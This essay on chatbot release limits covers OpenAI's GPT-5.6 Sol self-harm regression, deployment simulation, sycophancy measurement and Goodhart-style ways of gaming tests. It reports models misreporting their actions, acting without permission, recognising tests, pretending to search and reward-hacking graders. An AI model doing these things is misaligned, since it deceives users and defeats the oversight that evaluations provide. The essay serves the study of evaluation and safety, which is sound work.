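On August 6, 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users on the paid Plus and Pro plans a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most other users were due to get a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, within the week. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) promised more focused answers, fewer factual errors, and a correction "when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". A separate system card covers the safety results.

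Three of those results come from conversations with adversarial simulated users. Each score is the share of the chatbot's replies that comply with OpenAI's policy:

| | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Mental health | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 |

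Sol replaced the June update. In offline tests, the share of replies about self-harm that broke the policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, which OpenAI reported as a statistically significant regression. OpenAI released Sol anyway because online tests had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the offline and online results differed.

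Would a limit have blocked the release? That depends on the comparator and the margin, even if the measured scores are taken as exact:

| Limit on replies that break the policy | Self-harm | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 points above the June update | Fail (+6.6) | Fail (+2.8) | Pass (+1.0) |
| At most 5 points above the June update | Fail (+6.6) | Pass (+2.8) | Pass (+1.0) |
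| At most 1.5 times the June rate | Fail (3.0 times) | Fail (3.5 times) | Fail (2.1 times) |
| At most 2 points above GPT-5.3 Instant | Pass (−8.5) | Fail (+2.6) | Pass (+0.3) |
| At most 10% | Pass (9.9%) | Pass (3.9%) | Pass (1.9%) |

The June update was the right comparison for the August 6 decision because people were already using it and OpenAI could have left it in place. Defenders of the release could still point to GPT-5.3 Instant, which broke the self-harm policy almost twice as often as Sol. It could also seem unfair to hold Sol to the June score, which was far above anything OpenAI had achieved before. If every improvement becomes the new minimum, a company has a reason not to improve too much at once.

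OpenAI called Sol "largely comparable" to the June update apart from self-harm, so the drop in the emotional reliance score from 0.989 to 0.961 was presumably not statistically significant. In that case, the confidence interval for the 2.8-point worsening includes zero and, if roughly symmetric, also extends to at least 5.6 points. Sol would then fail the non-inferiority rule even with a five-point margin, although the table shows a pass.

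The self-harm problem appeared only in the simulated conversations, so a company that tested only single replies would have missed it. On OpenAI's test of single replies to difficult self-harm prompts, Sol scored 0.934 and the June update scored 0.937. On a similar test for teenagers, Sol scored slightly higher.

### Should live results override a failed test?

One argument for OpenAI's decision is that difficult prompts predict live behavior poorly. Williams and colleagues checked how well OpenAI's tests with difficult prompts had predicted whether a type of disallowed content would become more or less common after a release. Among types whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests got the direction right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Those tests used fixed prompts, so tests with simulated users may predict better, but OpenAI builds both kinds of test around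 cases that its earlier models handled badly.

OpenAI also runs its evaluations without the finished product's safeguards. Sol did significantly worse than the June update on disallowed sexual content too, but OpenAI said an extra safeguard keeps graphic erotic material from reaching users. Testers can check such a claim before release by running the same prompts through the finished product.

The first argument against an override is that OpenAI reported only that it had observed no increase in the online tests. The system card doesn't give the rates, number of conversations or confidence interval for those tests, so readers can't tell how large an increase they ruled out.

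An override also gives a bad update two chances. Suppose the offline test wrongly passes a harmful update 2.5% of the time, and a small live test misses the harm 60% of the time. If passing either test is enough and their errors are independent, the update gets through with probability

$$1 - 0.975 \times 0.40 = 0.61.$$

The strict offline test has then become almost irrelevant.

The offline test shows how the chatbot treats someone who keeps pressing it over a long conversation about self-harm. Few users do that, so the average live rate could stay flat even if those users fared worse. To collect the live evidence, the company also has to expose users to the behavior that the offline test already found.

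A company could reasonably allow an override if it wrote down the conditions before testing. The live test would have to cover the same behavior in the same kind of conversation, and rule out an increase larger than a stated margin. Until then, only a small share of users would have the update. OpenAI has enough traffic to meet such a condition and perhaps did, but outsiders can't tell from the evidence it published.

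Seven weeks later, OpenAI treated an offline regression differently, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). The model wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and stopping it from being lazy, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy. So OpenAI does sometimes block a model for being worse than its predecessor, even when it has improved in another way.

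*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) welcomed the decision but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. A published limit would partly meet that objection, since outsiders could check whether the company had followed its own rule in both cases.

### Forecasting live behavior before release

Companies can learn how a new version is likely to behave in live use without exposing anyone to it. In deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues take real conversations with the current version, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new version write the next reply. They search these replies for new kinds of misbehavior, finalize the instructions for the graders, and estimate how common each kind will be. After release, they run the same graders on live conversations to check their estimates.

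The team studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For the disallowed content, simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. Simulation was correct 84% of the time across all the types of misbehavior the team tracked, which also included deceiving users about tool use. The 92% and 84% figures exclude changes smaller than a factor of 1.5.

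Simulated conversations also look real to the model. When the team had a model classify conversations as tests or ordinary use, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A chatbot may behave better than usual when it can tell it is being tested.

The forecasts of exact rates were less accurate. For GPT-5.4, simulation did better in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming that nothing would change. It also predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies the model would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, but the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real product, which engineers can reduce.

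OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) used the method to compare the original GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5. OpenAI simulated both models so that flaws in the simulation would largely cancel out. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It found no other significant changes. OpenAI tested nine categories at a 10% significance level without correcting for multiple tests, so it should expect about one false alarm even if nothing had changed. It judged the rise in sexual content to be within its "safety bar" but didn't give a number for the bar.

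These forecasts don't settle the dispute over August, because they concern an earlier version of Sol and a different comparator. The August system card has no forecast of this kind. A simulation restricted to recent conversations about self-harm would have been a good way to investigate the offline failure before release.

It might still have missed the problem. The new version writes only one reply in each simulated conversation, and everything before that comes from the old version. If Sol gradually leads a conversation somewhere worse, a single reply may not show it. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments, but they were forecasting other kinds of misbehavior. They also note that a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million.

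A simulation could forecast sycophancy in the same way if its grader had been checked. Outside researchers could try this too, using public data. With WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the team was right 63.9% of the time when predicting which of two models would behave better.

### Measuring live conversations in private

After release, the company has to label huge numbers of private conversations, ideally without employees reading them. Anthropic does this with a tool called Clio. Language models read and label the conversations, and researchers work with the resulting counts and with summaries of large groups of similar conversations.

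Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment", by which they mean that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't fit their own values. A small model first removed conversations that clearly had nothing to do with this, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of risk, and looked for signs that the harm had actually happened:

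| Risk | What happens | Severe risk | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms delusions or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgments | The user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | 0.01–0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves personal decisions to the chatbot | 0.01–0.076% | 0.018% |

The last column isn't a subset of the one before it, because the team also looked for actual harm in conversations with moderate risk. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written and immediately regretted it.

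Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs through sycophantic validation. In some conversations, it agreed that the user was a prophet or the target of a conspiracy. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

These figures are precise enough to support a limit on changes. To have a 90% chance of detecting a 50% increase in severe distortion of beliefs, a company would need about 138,000 conversations per version, but the classifier would also have to be more accurate. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, a measure that counts a severe case rated "moderate" as agreement. The first filter also discarded slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations.

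The team then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Ratings were above average even when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. They fell below average only when conversations showed signs of actual harm to people's actions or value judgments, and those signs often included regret. A company that relied on approval ratings to detect problems would therefore mistake some of the worst conversations for good ones.

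### Sycophancy when people ask for advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy more directly. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automated grader judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

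Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. When users pushed back, the rate was 18%, twice the rate when they didn't. Users asked for guidance in only 6% of all conversations, so the sycophantic ones make up about 0.5% of Claude's total traffic. A change in sycophancy in relationship advice would barely affect the overall rate, so the company should set a separate limit for relationship advice.

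Under such a limit, the company would need about 9,800 relationship conversations per version to have a 90% chance of passing an equally good update, assuming a true rate of 25% and a two-point margin. Anthropic's million conversations included about 4,500 relationship conversations.

Anthropic used the results to train Claude Opus 4.7 on invented conversations about relationships, and reports half as much sycophancy on that subject as in Opus 4.6. This figure comes from a stress test, not from live use. The new model was given real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and continued them as though it had written the earlier replies, which makes it harder to change course. But as with OpenAI's emotional reliance benchmark, choosing cases that older models failed can exaggerate the improvement. Running the same grader on live conversations with both models would check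 the figure.

### What live data miss

Live conversations show very little of what happens after they end. Someone who quits a job on a chatbot's advice may regret it a year later and never tell it, so Sharma and colleagues regard their rates of actual harm as a lower bound. Anthropic notes that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and suggests interviewing people afterward.

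Some conversations never enter the data. For their simulations, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, which a person might well choose for a painful subject.

Changes in who uses a chatbot, or what for, can also look like changes in the chatbot. Suppose 8% of relationship conversations and 1% of all others are risky. If relationship conversations grow from 5% to 10% of traffic, the overall rate rises from 1.35% to 1.70%, though the chatbot treats everyone as before. The company can correct for this by measuring the rate $r_d$ for each subject $d$ and combining the rates with fixed weights $w_d$, such as each subject's share of traffic before the update:

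$$\text{adjusted rate} = \sum_d w_d\, r_d.$$

The correction isn't always enough. In the rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the risk of disempowerment rose during 2025, at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Risky subjects had become more common, but the risk had also increased within those subjects. The new models may have been worse, more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations, or users may have become more open about their problems. The team couldn't separate these explanations. Randomly assigning users to the old and new versions would have helped.

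Random assignment alone doesn't solve the problem of memory. When someone who has used a chatbot for months receives an update, the new model starts with memory built up under the old one, so early live results measure that combination. As new conversations add to the memory, the chatbot may become more sycophantic toward some people and not others, and a two-week test could end before that difference appears.

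An average also doesn't show how harm is distributed among users. Suppose 10,000 people have ten conversations each, and 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations are harmful. This could mean that 1,000 people each had one harmful conversation, or that 100 people had only harmful ones. The rate is 1% in both cases, but the 100 people are in much greater danger. A live limit should therefore also cover the share of users who have several harmful conversations, measured separately for each week since they received the update. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so their method would need a privacy-preserving way to link one person's conversations before it could support such a limit.

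## How a developer can meet a fixed limit without improving behavior

An update can pass its offline limits, stay within its margins in live use, and still treat people no better than the previous version did. A limit applies to a measurement, and a company can often improve a measurement without improving the behavior it is meant to track. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

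Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing by a noisy score also selects for luck | The candidate with the lowest capitulation rate owes part of its lead to chance |
| Extremal | The score tracks the goal in the usual range but not at the extremes | Models that give in less often usually have better judgment, but one that never gives in ignores valid corrections |
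| Causal | An intervention changes the score without changing the goal | Training removes the praise that often opens a flattering reply, but the reply still takes the user's side |
| Adversarial | Somebody with a different goal exploits the score | A team with a target for daily users looks for the most habit-forming version that still passes |

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law is unavoidable because every measurement contains some error. It is also the mildest variant, since a better score usually still means a somewhat better chatbot. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law "weak" when further optimization is useless and "strong" when it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the gap between score and goal is very large. A top-scoring reply is probably still decent if the grader makes only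 small mistakes, but if the grader greatly overrates a few strange replies, training may lead the chatbot to produce them.

### What happens as training pushes harder

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimized a language model to score well on one of the smaller reward models. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score, which represented true quality, rose at first and then fell.

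When they generated many replies and kept the one with the highest score, true quality followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here *d* measures how far the selected replies have moved from what the original model would typically write, and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gain is gone. The team fitted this curve using up to 1,000 replies per prompt, then confirmed it with 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a similar curve fitted better, with β log *d* in place of β*d*. Training the reward model on more comparison data raised true quality and reduced the decline past the peak.

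The rise and fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks replies correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. Errors matter when they favor the kind of reply that training selects for. A company can retrain its reward model on new human feedback as it finds errors, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that each round helps less than the last.

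A pass-or-fail limit should cause less trouble than a reward, because a company gains nothing by doing better than the limit requires. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) therefore suggests using a measure as a minimum standard instead of maximizing it. The advantage disappears if the company also trains on the score, as OpenAI did with a sycophancy score for GPT-5, or keeps submitting candidate models until one passes.

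### Training on cases that resemble the test

A company that wants a less sycophantic chatbot will collect conversations in which the old version flattered people and train the new one on better replies. It will probably build its test from similar conversations. The test score may then improve much more than the chatbot's behavior does in other conversations.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured an effect of this kind on Chatbot Arena, the public site where people compare chatbots. They fine-tuned a model several times with different shares of Arena conversations in the training data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit for other tasks.

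A developer can't train a model out of sycophancy without examples of it, so training on cases similar to those in the test isn't cheating. But a company shouldn't treat the resulting score as evidence about unfamiliar cases. The jump in OpenAI's emotional reliance score in October 2025 may not carry over to unfamiliar cases either, because OpenAI had built the test around its earlier models' failures.

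A company can find out how much of an improvement is general by comparing the gain on the familiar test with the gain on newly written prompts of the same kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two ways of doing this. After training had finished, OpenAI wrote some of its tests of whether the model respects restrictions. It also tested the model against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), half of which came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. A company could likewise train against sycophancy with one simulated user and test with a different one. Models can also recognize tests, and OpenAI says that when this happens, the results can be treated much like results on material the model saw in training.

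### Picking the luckiest candidate

Suppose a company trains 20 candidates that all give in to exactly 10% of unjustified objections, and it tests each on 2,000 prompts. The standard error of each measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.67 \text{ percentage points}.$$

On average, the lowest of 20 independent measurements falls 1.87 standard errors below the true value. The candidate with the lowest score therefore looks about 1.25 points better than it is. The effect is smaller if all the candidates get the same prompts, because an easy set then lowers every candidate's score.

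Real candidates differ, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much to expect if true quality and measurement error both follow a normal distribution:

$$\text{expected true rate} = \text{average} + (\text{measured rate} - \text{average}) \times \frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}} + V_{\text{error}}}.$$

The two *V*s are the variances of the true rates and of the error. If the true rates have a standard deviation of half a percentage point around 10%, and one candidate measures 8.5%, its expected true rate is about 9.5%, so only about a third of the apparent improvement is real.

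Companies do select models in this way. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4, and that the site let some companies publish only the score they preferred. To see how much scores vary by chance, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the site, but a 17-point gap is unsurprising when each score has a margin of error of about 20 points.

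Requiring developers to test a frozen candidate on separate prompts solves this problem with little extra work, because any luck that helped the candidate win won't carry over to those prompts. The record should also state how many candidates the company tried. For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

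### Pleasing the grader

Training can also teach a model to exploit a grader's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. An automated grader checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share it marked as met. Three stronger models from different companies then applied the same criteria, but their verdicts were not used in training.

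When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and leveled off. At each checkpoint, the team looked at the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these judgments early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate grader, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

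The grader's most common mistake was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. A sycophancy test might require a reply to both acknowledge the user's feelings and say where the user went wrong. If the grader made this mistake, the model could learn to offer sympathy and leave out the criticism.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

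The clearest warning is a widening gap between the training grader's score and an independent grader's, so the company should never train the model with the grader it uses for its limit. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second grader. They had the model write replies with the criteria in its instructions, then calculated how much less probable those replies would be without the criteria. In every main run, this difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. But the panel, like the graders, consisted of language models and may have missed some of the same problems, so people still need to label a sample.

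### Moving to flattery that nobody counts

Even an accurate grader can't make up for missing criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from the original model with answers from a version trained with the better grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the criteria was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for things it should avoid. Sycophancy is mostly something an answer should avoid, and nobody can list every form of it.

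When OpenAI released GPT-5, one critic argued that penalizing obvious sycophancy while still rewarding its effects would teach a chatbot to flatter people without their noticing. Human flatterers learn this too, because people dislike flattery they recognize. The critic accepted that less blatant sycophancy was a large improvement for now, but expected the hidden kind to be more dangerous in the long run.

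The formula for how rewards change a model, from the work by Shapira and colleagues, shows when this would happen. Suppose a model starts with 60% honest replies, 20% openly flattering ones and 20% that quietly take the user's side. Users' approval adds one point to the reward for both sycophantic kinds, and a sycophancy grader subtracts three points for open flattery only. With β = 1, training has these effects:

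| | Honest | Openly flattering | Quietly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Approval and penalty | 51% | 2% | 46% |
| Penalty only | 74% | 1% | 25% |

In the middle row, the sycophancy detected by the grader would fall from 20% to 2%, while the true total would rise from 40% to 49%. If approval earns no reward, the true total falls to 26%. The argument therefore depends on whether training still rewards sycophancy that the grader misses.

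Two studies from 2026 suggest that open flattery and agreement don't always rise and fall together. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) used an automated grader to score 175 replies, written to represent seven levels of sycophancy, on scales from 0 to 4. At the highest level, replies averaged 4.00 for overt flattery and 0.96 for conforming to the user's beliefs. At the middle level, they averaged 1.20 for flattery and 1.56 for conforming. A chatbot that moved from the highest level to the middle would lose most of its open flattery but conform slightly more. The replies came from a constructed dataset, so they don't show that training causes such a shift.

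In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had to identify which of five conditions had produced a reply: three kinds of sycophancy, anti-sycophancy or a baseline. It was correct 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Only the amount of flattery clearly separated the three kinds of sycophancy. The model still gave all three much higher overall sycophancy scores than the baseline, so it could detect sycophancy but often couldn't identify which kind.

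To test the critic's argument directly, a company could train two versions of a model that differ only in whether the sycophancy penalty was applied. People would discuss a real conflict with one version, then rate how flattering it seemed and how much they thought they were in the right. If the penalty made the chatbot seem less flattering but left people just as convinced that they were right, that would support the critic. If it reduced both the apparent flattery and people's conviction, the worry would be unfounded for that model. An easier check is to present a conflict from each person's side, as ELEPHANT does, provided the company has never trained on that test. The drop of 69% to 75% that OpenAI measured in live use doesn't settle the question, because a grader that detected only obvious sycophancy could have produced it.

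### Becoming stubborn or cold

The easiest way to stop a chatbot from giving in to users is to make it distrust them. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this on 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly, with a simulated user then suggesting the right answer. After fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy examples, the models accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. With a method that trained their reasoning instead, they accepted 64.8% to 79.6%.

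Researchers disagree about how closely the two behaviors are connected. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that they rely on overlapping parts of a model, and that training for both goals at once often still sacrificed one. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that they rise and fall together when a model can't finish its reasoning, but vary separately when it can. Some of the apparent conflict may therefore come from tests that cut replies short, so a company should allow full-length replies in its tests.

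A company can tell better judgment from stubbornness by presenting the same claim as coming from the user or from a source described as reliable. A model with better judgment resists the user's unsupported claim but still follows the source, while a stubborn model resists both. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) made this comparison across several models and remedies, and found that the rates of following the user and following the source tended to rise and fall together.

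A capitulation rate can also fall because a model has become more confident in its answers. Suppose an objection lowers a model's confidence by 30 percentage points, and the model gives in when its confidence drops below 50%. It gives in if it starts at 70% but not if it starts at 95%, although the objection lowers its confidence by the same amount. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that post-training changes a model's firmness far more than it changes the influence of a user's claim. Greater firmness is harmless when the answer is right, but a firmer model may also keep wrong answers when users correct it. A company should therefore report how far objections shift the model's confidence, along with how often it gives in.

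A developer can also meet the limit by making the chatbot cold, because some benchmarks penalize any warmth. A score for calibrated validation, like the one in FIGS, would reveal this.

### Using up the margin

When a rule sets a maximum, people tend to treat it as a target. Manheim gives the example of limits on airline crews' working hours. Airlines now try to schedule crews as close to the maximum as possible, so crews may be more overworked than they were before the rule.

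A chatbot can end up near the limit without anyone aiming for it. Suppose more agreeable versions bring users back more often, and the company releases the most popular candidate that passes. That candidate will usually be one of the most sycophantic versions the limit allows. It will probably also be slightly more sycophantic than its score suggests, because candidates near the limit are more likely to pass when the test underestimates their sycophancy.

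Several releases in a row that score just inside the limit would be a warning sign. Comparing each release with the original version limits how much behavior can worsen across the series. The company could also publish how much of the allowed margin each update used and how it benefited users.

### Changing the test

In its August 2026 system card, OpenAI warned that scores from earlier cards generally aren't comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and test sets change over time. There are good reasons for such changes. For example, OpenAI dropped two older security tests from the GPT-6 Astra card because recent models had mastered them.

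Changing a test can still hide a decline. Suppose the old chatbot failed 10% of the old test and the new one fails 8% of a revised test. If the old chatbot would have failed only 6% of the revised test, the update is worse even though the reported failure rate fell. The company should run both chatbots on both tests for at least one release, which takes little effort if the old chatbot still works. It should also announce the change to the test before it sees the update's scores. After OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests in September 2026, it published GPT-6 Astra's results on the revised tests as well, so later models can be compared with it.

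### Ordinary development and deliberate gaming

None of this requires bad intentions:

| Problem | How ordinary development causes it | What would make it deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on similar cases | Training data and test data both come from user complaints | Writing training examples from the test prompts |
| Lucky candidate | The team tests every candidate and releases the best scorer | Retesting until one passes and hiding the failures |
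| Pleasing the grader | The company saves money by using one grader for everything | Choosing the grader that reports the lowest rate |
| Uncounted flattery | User ratings still reward whatever the sycophancy score misses | Leaving a known kind of flattery out of the test |
| Stubbornness | The users in the training examples are always wrong | Dropping the warranted-update rate after it falls |
| Used-up margin | The product team prefers the most popular version that passes | Tuning a version to land just inside the limit |
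| Changed test | The old test has become too easy | Replacing a test because the update failed it |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which Baumann and colleagues reexamined research that used language models to label text. Ordinary variation in the choice of model and prompt led to wrong conclusions on 31% of the hypotheses. Someone who chose the setup in bad faith could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

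Outsiders who see only the final score can't tell ordinary problems from cheating, and users suffer the same harm either way. A well-meaning company can fix most of the ordinary problems by recording its choices in advance and keeping its training and testing teams apart. If the company is willing to cheat, someone outside it has to control the test.

### Keeping the test out of reach

A test kept secret from developers works well the first time. After that it is less secret, because developers learn from the results what kind of case they failed. Manheim therefore recommends secret measures mainly for single use, like school exams that change every year, but notes that knowing the usual type of question still gives an advantage.

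New prompts cost money. A two-point margin might need 2,100 shared prompts, so five updates a year would use up 10,500. Each new set will also be slightly easier or harder than the last, so the company has to run the old version on it too. Drawing each test at random from a very large pool is cheaper. Developers may learn what is in the pool, but they can't know which prompts will be drawn, so they have to do well on all of them. This method fails if the pool leaves out an important situation.

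Under outside custody, an independent organization keeps the prompts and graders and runs the test. This removes the developer's temptation to look at them, but it adds delay, and the company may have to share confidential models or private conversations. The custodian also needs independent funding. Manheim warns that people judged by the results may leak the secret, and a custodian that depends on the company for its next contract could face similar pressure.

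When an outside tester sends prompts to a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, the company also receives every prompt. Singh and colleagues note that companies which host their own models on Chatbot Arena can collect all the prompts sent to those models. The tester can discard prompts after one use, forbid the company to keep them, or run the model on separate computers.

### Using measures that fail in different ways

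A developer who exploits one measure may still fail another, but only if the two have different weaknesses. If three tests share a grader, all three can miss the same subtle flattery. A more useful set might check whether the chatbot reverses its answers to factual questions, check how it responds to the same conflict told from each side, and include ratings by people who don't know which version of the chatbot they are reading.

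Using several graders helps even within one test. In a safety benchmark that Messing analyzed, differences between graders accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the result, and the wording of the grading prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but required nine times as many gradings. On data from Chatbot Arena, designs of this kind reduced the room for gaming by about 43%. Adding graders doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

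How easily a developer can rig a limit also depends on how the company combines the measures. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place. A limit on an average can be very easy to rig. Suppose a chatbot fails 10% of the cases in each of four tests and 20% in a fifth, and the average may not exceed 10%. Training on one of the first four tests until the chatbot no longer fails any of its cases lowers the average from 12% to 10%. The update then passes, although the chatbot still fails 20% of the cases in the fifth test.

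Paired limits prevent this kind of trade, but they require a second test that is often harder to build. They also fail if the two tests differ in some obvious way. If users always give a reason when their objection is justified and never when it isn't, a model can pass both tests by giving in to anyone who offers a reason, however bad. The tests therefore need to include unjustified objections with poor arguments and valid corrections with hardly any argument.

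Outcome checks, such as whether people are willing to apologize after discussing a quarrel with the chatbot, are the hardest to game because they come closest to measuring what the company is supposed to protect. They are too slow to run on every update, so they may be best used once a year to check the faster tests. If versions with better sycophancy scores no longer lead to better outcomes, the company needs a new test. OpenAI does something similar with its tests of health answers, and found that gains on HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' tasks, predicted gains on other held-out tests much better than gains on the older HealthBench did.

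### Correcting for a known exploit

HealthBench also shows how to correct a score that developers can inflate. Graders check each answer against a list of criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. To estimate the effect, OpenAI ran several of its models at different levels of wordiness. It now adjusts the score of each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, by

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - k\,\frac{\ell - 2{,}000}{500},$$

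where ℓ is the length in characters and *k* is 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, 2.99 for HealthBench and 3.92 for its hardest questions. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points.

Adjusting scores for answer length can change which model looks best. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives adjusted scores on the hardest questions of 25.25 for KMed-31B, a medical model, and 41.21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, and Sol's about 1,700. Reversing the adjustment gives roughly 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for Sol, which puts KMed-31B ahead.

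When a score is adjusted for length, developers can aim for the adjusted score. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose makers knew HealthBench Professional's scoring formula and told the system to cut wordiness but keep the medical content. Its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and its score improved. The shorter length alone was worth about 4.7 points. OpenAI may have wanted this, since doctors have little time for padding. But the same formula would reward a system for leaving out a useful warning if the criteria didn't mention it.

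Building a correction into training is less reliable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a length penalty didn't stop quality from declining under heavy optimization, and might have made the decline worse.

A sycophancy test could use a similar correction. The company would have a model rewrite a sample of replies to remove the praise but keep the verdict, then run the grader again. If the sycophancy score fell sharply, the grader would be responding mostly to style, and the company could subtract that effect when comparing versions. It would have to repeat this for every update, because the next version might flatter people in a different style. It would also need staff to try to beat each new test before adopting it, because it can't correct for exploits it hasn't found.

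## What companies and laws already require

A company can record its limits in advance and let outsiders run its tests, but unless a promise or a law binds it, it can drop these precautions as soon as a popular update fails the tests. An obligation to meet a limit has to specify a measure and a number, and require the company to commit to both before testing. To have any force, it also has to give outsiders a way to check the result and set a consequence for failure.

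### Reporting a score and being bound by one

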